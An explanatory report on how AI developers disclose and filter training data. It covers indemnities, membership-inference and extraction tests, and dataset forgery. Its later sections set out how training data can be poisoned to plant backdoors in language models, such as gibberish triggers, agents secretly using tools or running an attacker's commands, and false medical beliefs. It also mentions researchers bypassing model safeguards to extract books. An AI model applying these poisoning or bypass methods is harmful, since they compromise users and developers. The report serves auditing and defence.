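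The model was still very good at these tasks. Anthropic gave it known flaws in the Firefox browser and asked it to write working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. It succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, succeeded in 221. Anthropic thinks the skill probably comes from general improvements, which is plausible, since a model that writes and debugs software well has learned much of what an attacker needs.

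The UK AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Opus 5 on simulated computer networks. The model completed a full attack on a company network in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly defended networks from the inside. The simulations had no human defenders, so the results may overstate what it could do against a real company. They still show considerable skill, so "not specifically trained for cyber tasks" does not mean that the model is incapable of them. Anthropic itself relies on other safeguards, including a classifier that blocks suspicious conversations.

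Filtering the corpus might not have helped much here. In its description of GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to dangerous knowledge, Anthropic warns that some skills may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Hacking seems a likely example, because defenders and ordinary programmers need to understand many of the same flaws that attackers exploit.

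### What customers get instead

A business that buys access to a model can rarely inspect the training data. It gets general statements like those in the table and usually some promises in its contract.

| Source | Wording | What a customer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summary for GPT-6 Astra | "We use advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information from training data" | How much personal information remained |
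| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5 | "We conduct due diligence on the training data that we use" | What Anthropic checks, and what it has rejected |
| Anthropic, notice on personal data | Some material "will incidentally contain personal information" | Whose information, and how sensitive it is |

The most valuable contractual promise is often an indemnity, under which the developer pays the customer's legal costs and damages if somebody sues. For example, if a novelist sued an advertising agency over text from a chatbot, the developer might have to defend the agency. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced indemnities for business customers in late 2023. Google's explicitly covered claims about its training data as well as its models' output.

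These indemnities mainly cover intellectual property, and generally don't cover a regulator's investigation into personal data or harm caused by weapons information a model provides. They also have exceptions, such as for customers who deliberately copy a protected work. An indemnity is weak evidence that the data is clean, because a rich company can afford to cover claims over material it knows is in the data.

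A warranty is a promise that a particular fact is true, for example that the developer removed all known child abuse images. If the fact is false, the customer can claim compensation. A warranty would be closer to what a cautious buyer wants, but standard terms for AI services usually disclaim most warranties. The Apache 2.0 licence, under which OpenAI released gpt-oss and LAION released its cleaned dataset, does the same. A large customer may be able to negotiate a warranty, but would still have trouble discovering a breach without access to the data.

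Many buyers also send suppliers a questionnaire. A supplier can honestly answer "yes" to "Do you filter training data for illegal content?" whether its filter catches 99% of that content or 40%. Buyers would learn more by asking which hash lists the supplier used and on what date, how many documents it removed, and whether it measured the filter's accuracy on real training data, though they would still have to trust the answers.

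Capability tests are the most direct way to judge whether a model is dangerous, and a buyer can run some of them itself. For example, Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. A customer learns more about the risk from that assessment than from a statement that Anthropic filtered the data, but learns nothing about whether the training data contained pirated novels or scans of passports. To check for those, outsiders would need statistical tests for particular texts, or the data itself.

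People whose information is in the corpus can ask Anthropic what personal data it processes about them and request its deletion, but Anthropic warns that these rights are limited and that acting on requests about training data is complex. Someone who doesn't know that a website published her résumé is also unlikely to ask.

Anthropic also writes that how long it keeps personal data depends partly on how long it needs the data to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". If it keeps the rest of its training data for the same reasons, an independent auditor could check a warranty against the stored files, and a large enough customer could require such an audit in its contract.

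## Can tests from outside show that a corpus was not used?

Without the stored files, an outsider can still test the finished model. If a chatbot recites several pages of a little-known novel, its developer almost certainly trained it on a copy. If it can't, the developer may have excluded the novel, or the novel may have appeared only once among trillions of words of training data and the model retained too little to repeat it. It is therefore much easier to show that a developer used a corpus than that it didn't.

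### Extracting memorised text

In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the start of a text and compares the model's continuation with the original. Researchers usually take 100 tokens of known text, supply the first 50, and count a success only if the model produces the other 50 exactly.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. They first had to bypass the developers' safeguards for Claude and GPT-4.1.

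These are the most striking results, and they aren't typical. In an earlier study, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had reproduced most of the books at length. Even so, most of the experiments, which covered 11 books in copyright, recovered 10% of the text or less.

The 4% figure for GPT-4.1 is also hard to interpret because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. The figure therefore reflects OpenAI's safeguards at least as much as what the model had memorized. An author who got only refusals could not tell from them whether OpenAI had used her book.

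A success is much stronger evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, estimate the chance that a model would produce a passage it had never trained on:

false-alarm rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If a 50-token passage had just two plausible choices for each token, there would be 2^50, or about 10^15, possible continuations. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of getting the right one by luck.

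This estimate assumes that the continuations were about equally likely beforehand, which isn't true of predictable text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists passages that a model completed word for word after the researchers had filtered them out of its training data. They include a run of dates in December, the alphabet, and the US presidents with their terms of office. A model can complete these from a pattern or from other pages on the same subject.

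Near-copies cause a similar problem. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of this experiment on a small OLMo 2 model, in which the researchers removed every exact copy of 1,000 memorised passages from the training data. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other standard wording. Removing one version of a licence presumably leaves many others that differ only in the year or the author's name.

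A chapter of a novel is far less predictable than a licence, but its best-known lines also appear in reviews, fan sites and study guides. A model that can quote the opening sentence may have learned it from any of these. Only reproducing a long passage is good evidence that the corpus contained the book. Tests on the model can't show where that copy came from, though the court records on Anthropic's and Meta's downloads could.

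### Membership inference

Most documents in a training corpus are not memorised well enough for anyone to extract. Membership inference looks for a fainter sign, which is that a model tends to predict a text slightly better if it has already trained on it. The usual measure of this is the loss, an average over the text's n tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)]

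Here p is the probability the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61; if it gives every token 25%, the loss is 1.39. In the simplest test, a text counts as a "member" of the training data if its loss is below some threshold.

That rule tends to flag any text that is easy to predict, such as a nursery rhyme or a standard contract. Other tests try to correct for this. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared five of them on Pythia, a model trained on a public dataset called the Pile. They took members from the part of the Pile used for training and non-members from the part its makers had held back.

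Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. A perfect test scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. These are the results for the largest Pythia model across the whole Pile:

| Test | How it scores a text | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | loss(x) | 0.513 |
| Reference model | loss(x) − loss(x) under another model | 0.558 |
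| Compression | loss(x) / size of x after compression | 0.515 |
| Neighbours | loss(x) − average loss of slightly altered copies | 0.511 |
| Min-k% | Average of −log p over the 20% of tokens the model found least likely | 0.521 |

When Duan and colleagues set the threshold so that the tests wrongly flagged only 1% of non-members, the tests generally identified fewer than 3% of members. GitHub code was an exception, with some tests identifying over 20% of members. The researchers think this happened because the way they removed duplicates left unusual code as the non-members.

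They give two main reasons for the poor results. First, developers train on most of their data about once, so each document has little effect on the model. Second, documents overlap: on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data, so a model had already trained on much of a supposedly new article.

Small changes to a text also make the tests fail. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase documents that were in the training data. A threshold that flagged 1% of real documents outside the training data flagged at most 0.2% of these paraphrases. A newspaper worried about synthetic data has the opposite problem, which is probably just as hard to detect, because the newspaper holds the original and the developer may have trained on a paraphrase.

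### Comparing a model with others like it

A stronger test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), uses many reference models instead of one. The tester trains each of them on a random half of a large collection, so about half of the models train on any given document. She calculates the document's loss under every model, then fits one bell curve to the losses from models that had the document and another to the losses from those that didn't. Finally, she compares how well each curve fits the loss under the suspect model:

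score(x) = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss)

For example, suppose the loss averages 2.0 for models trained on the document and 2.1 for those that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each group. If the suspect model's loss is 1.95, the score is about 2.7. That would raise a 50% suspicion to 73%, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test how well LiRA works. The models they tested had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and each was trained in a single pass over an amount of text suited to its size. Each test used 128 reference models, and the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. A rival method, RMIA, which compares a document's score with those of many other documents, did better than LiRA with four reference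 models but worse with more than 16.

The tests worked considerably better when training data was repeated. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. The tests should therefore work better on material that developers repeat during training, like the books in LLaMA's training data.

The results for individual documents raise more doubt about using LiRA as evidence. Of the 1,000 documents it rated most likely to be members, 287 were not. For many other documents, the classification was close to random and could change if the model had trained on its batches in a different order.

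Hayes and colleagues then examined whether anyone could extract the 713. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so in practice an extraction test would have wrongly indicated that none of the 713 were in the training data.

Running LiRA on a commercial model would also be very expensive. If each reference model cost as much as the larger Olmo 3 model, the full set of 128 would cost about $350 million. The tester would also have to guess the developer's training settings and the rest of its data.

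### Dataset inference

An author usually wants to know about all her books, not one paragraph, so a tester can combine many weak signals. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, proposed a way to do this:

1. The author supplies some of her published texts, along with similar texts that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts. The tester divides each set in two.
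2. The tester runs the first half of each set through the model and calculates 52 membership scores for every text, including versions of those in the table above.
3. She fits a formula that gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the published texts from the unpublished ones.
4. She applies the formula to the remaining texts, where a lower result means a text looks more like training data, and checks whether the published ones have a lower average than chance would explain.

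The last step is a t-test:

t = (unpublished average − published average) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts. The denominator shrinks as the number of texts grows. If the averages differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, 100 texts in each set give t = 0.7, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 texts in each set, t = 2.2, and the probability falls to about one in 80.

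Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia and 20 parts of the Pile. With 1,000 texts, it correctly detected all 20 at a significance level of 0.1, and it gave no false alarms when they compared two sets of texts that were both missing from the training data. This level is lenient, because it allows one false accusation in every ten tests of developers who did not use the data. But many of the p-values were below 10^-30, so the method would have detected many of the same datasets at a much stricter level.

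A negative result from a test this sensitive would be some evidence that a corpus wasn't used. But the datasets it detected had gone into training more or less whole. Suppose a developer filtered out 95% of a hazardous corpus and the tester doesn't know which 5% remains. The average difference between her two sets would shrink to a twentieth, and she would need 400 times as many texts to detect it, or 400,000 instead of 1,000. The method could show that a developer hadn't used the whole corpus, but it would probably miss the part that the filter let through.

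It also requires unpublished texts that closely match the published ones. A novelist may have old drafts, but nobody has a matching unpublished set for the world's virology papers or for a shadow library.

The original method needs the model's loss as well, which users of a commercial chatbot usually can't get. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version that needs only the model's written answers. It doesn't work if the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts. Its designers consider that case unsuitable for dataset inference, but it is the one that would matter most to someone auditing a filter.

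### Markers planted in advance

A publisher can make the test much more reliable by hiding a random nine-digit number, which researchers call a canary, in a page's code before posting an article. A crawler may collect the number, but readers won't see it. Later she calculates the model's loss on her number and on thousands of other random numbers, then sees where hers ranks.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model never trained on the marker, the chance of it ranking among the k lowest losses is at most:

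k / number of candidates

If the publisher's number is among the ten lowest of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%. This holds even if she knows nothing about the rest of the training data, because she made the random choice herself. But the marker has to be meaningless, because if people found it interesting enough to quote, the model could learn it from the quotes.

Markers are therefore the best of these tests for proving use, but they are no better than the others at proving exclusion. The program that extracts text from web pages may discard hidden code, including the marker, and keep the article. A publisher could repeat the marker across her site to make the model more likely to memorise it, but developers remove passages that recur on many pages. She also can't add a marker to copies of a book that pirates have already distributed.

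Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarks, which are subtle patterns in the choice of words. A tester can detect these in a model's output when as little as 5% of the model's training text carries them. But 5% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would be 500 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper or novelist has written.

### What access each test needs

| Test | Access to the model | What else the tester needs | Why it can miss a corpus that was used |
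|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Text output | The original text | Refusals; most documents aren't memorised |
| Membership inference by loss | Token probabilities | A reliable threshold | The signal is very weak |
| Membership inference with LiRA | Token probabilities | Many similar models | Training on a document once leaves little trace |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities, or text for the newer version | Unpublished texts of the same kind | The developer used only part of the corpus |
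| Planted markers | Token probabilities | A marker in place before collection | Processing removed the marker, or the model didn't memorise it |

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate all the token probabilities, so every test in the table is at least technically possible on such a model. The commercial interfaces that Ahmed and colleagues used for Claude, GPT-4.1, Gemini and Grok returned text but no probabilities. Some interfaces have offered probabilities for a few of the most likely next tokens, but these tests need the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies, including the unlikely ones.

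Outsiders therefore have the weakest tools for the most widely used models. Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could obtain the model's loss and run the test. A developer could agree to this without revealing its weights or data, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse.

A tester with access to the weights can also train the model further on the suspect material and see how quickly it learns, as O'Brien and colleagues did with material on biological weapons. Slow learning is probably the best outside evidence of exclusion, but it is evidence about a whole subject rather than particular documents. The test also works best when the model can be compared with an otherwise identical one trained on unfiltered data, which a developer might not have.

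### Why the error rates are uncertain

A membership test is convincing only if the tester can state its false-alarm rate, which Zhang and colleagues define as the probability that the test flags a text when the developer trained the model without it. Measuring this rate directly would require training the same model many times without the text, which is impossible for an outsider and too expensive for most developers.

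Testers therefore look for other texts that the developer can't have used, typically ones published after the model's cut-off date. But newer texts mention newer events and use newer words, so they are harder for a model to predict than older texts, even older texts it wasn't trained on. Duan and colleagues set thresholds that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on later texts. On unseen texts from the same period as the training data, those thresholds gave rates between 2.5% and 10.3%.

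Maini and colleagues ran the Min-k% test on two groups of Wikipedia articles that Pythia hadn't trained on, one old and one written after 2023. The test distinguished them with an AUC of 0.7, about as high as in earlier research that seemed to show it could detect training data. Since neither group was in the training data, the test must have been detecting the age of the articles.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off would reduce this problem, but developers don't always have a clear cut-off. For instance, OpenAI may have last collected a newspaper's site years before the latest date it gives for GPT-6 Astra's data. The newspaper's articles from just before that date would then be non-members too.

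Unpublished drafts have a different flaw. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne, and that a developer removes every line of her books from its corpus. A model trained on the remaining text would still predict the published version better than the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. Under dataset inference, this would count as evidence that the developer had used the books. The same could happen with any widely discussed work, though it matters much less for an obscure one.

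Tests also raise false alarms on texts that closely resemble members of the training set. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that this happens often, and pointed out that a company accused in court could use these errors to discredit the auditor. They think the tests can identify the kind of material a model has memorised but not the exact item.

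An auditor who wants to show that a corpus wasn't used also has to know how often the test misses material that the developer did use. She could measure this by running the test on similar material that she knows was used. For example, before concluding that a model wasn't trained on a set of pirated novels, she could check that the test detects other novels that the developer bought and trained on. But public summaries like OpenAI's and Anthropic's don't identify such material. With a list of datasets, she would know what was used and what wasn't, so she could measure both misses and false positives, although she would then have less need for the test.

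### What a negative result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used a certain corpus. Her test detects use 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. It is much better than the single-document tests that Duan and Hayes studied.

If she ran the test on 1,000 models, 500 of which were trained on the corpus, it would correctly flag 300 and wrongly flag 5. The other 695 would test negative, including 200 that were trained on the corpus. The chance that a developer used the corpus would therefore be 98% after a positive result (300 out of 305) and about 29% after a negative one (200 out of 695).

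In general, the chance that the developer used the corpus after a negative result is:

prior × miss rate / [prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The table shows how this changes with the quality of the test and the auditor's initial suspicion.

| Prior | Detects use | False alarms | Chance of use after a negative | Chance of use after a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 1% | 29% | 98% |
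| 50% | 60% | 10% | 31% | 86% |
| 50% | 3% | 1% | 49% | 75% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 5% | 99% |
| 90% | 60% | 1% | 78% | 99.8% |

A higher false-alarm rate mainly weakens a test's positive results. Its negative results are nearly uninformative if it rarely detects use. Outside GitHub code, the best detection rate Duan and colleagues achieved was roughly 3%. At that rate, a negative result lowers an auditor's estimate of the probability that the corpus was used from 50% to 49%. Lowering it to 5% would require a test that detects use about 95% of the time.

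The last row applies when there is already good reason for suspicion, such as court records showing that the developer downloaded the books. Even if a fairly good test then finds no sign of the books, there is still a 78% chance that the developer trained on them.

More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. If two independent tests with the original error rates were both negative, the 29% would fall to 14%. But if the model trained on the corpus only once and retained little of it, a second test of the same kind will probably miss it too. Combining an extraction test with planted markers and dataset inference would be better, though none of them can detect much if the model retained too little of the corpus.

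A 5% chance may also be too high. It might satisfy a publisher deciding whether to sue, but not a regulator who needs to know that a model contains no trace of a collection of child abuse images.

### Different data, same weights

If an auditor reran the training from the developer's records and got the same weights, that would be much stronger evidence than any of the tests above. But in theory it wouldn't prove that the developer had used the recorded data.

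*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains why a model's weights can fail to show which documents it was trained on. Training software adjusts the weights according to the average effect of the documents in a batch. Suppose one document would push a certain weight up by 1 and another would push it up by 5, for an average of 3. A batch of two different documents, with effects of 2 and 4, has the same average and so changes the weight by the same amount. Nobody could tell from the weight alone which pair the developer had used.

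The paper calls two datasets forgeable if, for every training record that uses one, there is a record that uses the other and passes through the same weights to within a tolerance ε. It proves that if ε is zero, the two datasets can produce exactly the same set of models. A developer could therefore train on pirated books and present a record that shows the same weights coming from other texts, with every calculation correct.

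*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies this idea to disputes over whether a text was in the training data. If an author's test flags her novel, the developer might respond with a training record that doesn't include it. A dishonest developer could also produce such a record, and the author would struggle to tell it from an honest one.

The proof, however, shows what follows if two datasets are exactly forgeable, not that any two real corpora are. Hiding a large collection of books also seems much harder than hiding one document. If books were as large a share of the training text as they were for LLaMA, nearly every batch would contain some. A forger would have to find substitutes for hundreds of thousands of batches, each changing billions of weights in almost the same way as the original batch.

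Rounding errors make even honest reruns differ slightly, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, which gives a forger some room to cheat. She can remove most of that room by requiring the developer to publish a hash of its data, in training order, before training begins. The developer then can't search afterwards for substitute data that would pass the check. Cryptographic proofs of training rely on a similar step.

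## How can poisoned data enter a training set, and how much is needed?

A hash published before training would stop a developer from swapping its data afterwards, but it would also lock in anything an attacker had already planted. An attacker can plant data without access to the developer's computers, because developers collect much of their data from places where almost anyone can publish.

The table lists the main ways in and the label that would probably cover each in a public description.

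| Route | Usual label | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages that change after someone indexes them | Public datasets | A site on a published list of links |
| Edits timed to a scheduled snapshot | Publicly available data | A page that anyone can edit |
| Comments on other people's pages | Publicly available or crawled data | A comment |
| Uploads to a public repository | Public datasets | An account |
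| Purchased or commissioned data | Licensed, partner or vendor data | A supplier, or someone who works for one |
| Chats and ratings | User data | One or more user accounts |
| Text from another model | Synthetic data | Something that model learned from or rewrote |

"Publicly available" could describe any of the first four, so the phrase gives a security team almost no help in deciding where to look.

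### Changed pages and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, assessed how feasible the first two routes were. They studied ten image datasets that, like LAION-5B, consist of links. Some of the links pointed to expired domain names, which anyone could buy and use to serve different images to people who later downloaded the dataset. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year.

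Even a much smaller share could be enough. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the altered copy. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought some of the lapsed domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

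Wikipedia was vulnerable for a different reason. It forbids crawling of its live site and instead publishes complete copies on a fixed schedule. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the copy is made stays in that copy permanently. From past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a copy. Their estimate ignored limits on how fast one person can edit, so the real figure would surely have been lower.

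Maintainers have since fixed part of the problem. Six of the datasets, four of them LAION's, now come with a SHA-256 hash for each image, and the most popular download program can reject images that don't match. LAION later used hashes, probably these, to remove child abuse images. The researchers also suggested that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order or hold each copy back for review. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

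The hash check discards a lot of data. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million images, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals. Most of the others had presumably just been resized or re-encoded. A developer that skipped the check to keep these images could still truthfully say it had used the public dataset.

This attack depended on published lists of links, which gives some support to developers who worry that disclosure helps attackers. But the remedy was to publish more information, namely the hashes.

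### Comments, uploads, ratings and rewrites

An attacker doesn't have to own a page to put text on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot. They then swapped planted text for real comments in their own copies of the pages and ran these through the filters that Ai2 built for Olmo 3. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering:

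0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage this. But they didn't try it on real websites, and some sites have defences against bots that their method couldn't detect. The same test showed that online advertisements are a poor way to insert poisoned text, because Common Crawl's copies don't contain the text of the ads.

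Graf's team could make this estimate only because Ai2 publishes its filters. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could use the same filters to check whether a planted comment would survive. Neither an attacker nor an independent researcher can easily run this check for a commercial model.

Uploads can include benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Developers have a reason to train on data that resembles a popular benchmark, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) examines how an attacker could exploit this. The amount of poison needed varied widely. On a tweet sentiment task, 100 poisoned examples gave a success rate of at least 99% in some scenarios, while 200 gave less than 8% in others.

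User data is a risk partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes work in which attackers altered such ratings so that a secret phrase would trigger harmful answers. For one common training method, poisoning 0.5% of the ratings was enough to cause harmful behaviour. A developer that uses ratings from the public would need to consider that some raters may be hostile.

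Synthetic data can still carry poison from the documents it is based on. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned documents, about two thirds of the planted claims, such as one car brand being better than another, survived in the new wording. The rewriting removed the signal from cruder attacks, such as strings of gibberish.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, that would be 10 billion tokens, or about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each, which few attackers could plant.

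Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The researchers aimed to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

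The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably worse text. The table gives the results for 250 documents, using Anthropic's charted values for the final rises.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Rise in perplexity (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
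| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The largest model had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest to dilute the poison, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. A hundred weren't enough for any model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

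They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. For this, they resumed training Pythia, the open-data model, from a public checkpoint and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. The researchers taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker might infiltrate one. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical this route is.

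The main experiment has important limits. Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and more of a nuisance than a danger. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion and GPT-6 Astra more than 10 trillion. The experiment's models also didn't go through post-training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

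Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to get their pages into the corpus than to write enough of them, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Graf's estimate for comments suggests that getting pages included is a real obstacle, but probably not a large one for a determined group.

### How the number changes with the behaviour

Research since then mostly supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed can be much higher than 250. *SilentCall* (2026) concerns agents, which are models that can use software tools. It describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with four billion weights so that a trigger would make it secretly use a tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at around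 1,000.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more worrying experiment, in which the backdoor was planted during pretraining. It was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when the agent saw a trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could easily occur on that company's computers. With this trigger and 32 attempts at each request, the largest finished agent ran the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

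That amount of poison came to about 500,000 documents. When the researchers used the rare string and cut the poison to 2,500 documents, still ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests. That figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents did slightly worse (0.8%). However, an attacker may not need a high success rate if thousands of people use the agent every day.

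Hu's experiment doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that Souly's result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

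Poisoned data can also plant false beliefs, which need no trigger. In *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made it more likely to give harmful medical answers, though it did as well as a clean model on standard medical tests. In one experiment, 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost about $5 to generate, increased harmful answers by 4.8%. The team estimated that attacking a model trained on two trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles. That estimate assumes the poisoned share must stay the same as training sets grow, and Souly's results suggest it may be too high. But the share could well matter more here than for a made-up trigger, because training data contains a great deal of accurate text about vaccines that could counteract a false claim.

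The share clearly matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned share ε increased. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and both varied with the model's size and the length of training. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything therefore needs far more material than one who wants to plant a single hidden reaction.

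### What survives later training

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it survives post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four behaviours in models with up to 7 billion weights by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. They then post-trained the models on clean examples and preferences to make them helpful and safe. Writing gibberish, revealing a private prompt, and favouring a certain product or false fact all persisted, but obeying harmful requests did not. Gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

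Hu's agents kept their backdoor almost intact. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% at the end. Larger models had higher success rates, and the smallest finished agent's was 13.1%. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. After fine-tuning, their smallest model (65 million weights) kept about 40% of a planted brand preference, while their two largest (709 million and 1.3 billion) kept less than 15%.

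These results are compatible because the behaviours are so different. Ordinary post-training data would rarely include Hu's triggers, so training on it would do little to remove the response. Hu's team also found that poison worked much better when it stated the rule in ordinary technical prose than when it imitated a chat, whereas Graf's team used short questions and answers.

Further training on clean data can deactivate or weaken some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a round of training on clean preferences deactivated a backdoor from the fine-tuning stage. Souly's language-switching backdoor also weakened slowly with continued training on clean text. A developer can't rely on this because it wouldn't know which kind of backdoor its model had. Hu's poisoned models matched clean ones on ordinary tests, so good scores wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

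### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned two image datasets by buying lapsed domains. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements. This is reasonable evidence that nobody had attacked those two datasets on a large scale by 2022, but it doesn't cover text, comments or user data.

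Some people openly try to poison training data. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free program that alters pictures so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. Many artists have used it to protest training without permission. It works in laboratory tests, but there is no public evidence that it has damaged a commercial model.

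The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, which led the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, to suggest in early 2025 that they might be meant for AI crawlers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time when asked about them. Alyukov and colleagues ran a different test for the *HKS Misinformation Review* that August and found false claims in only 5% of answers. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network on subjects that better sources hadn't covered.

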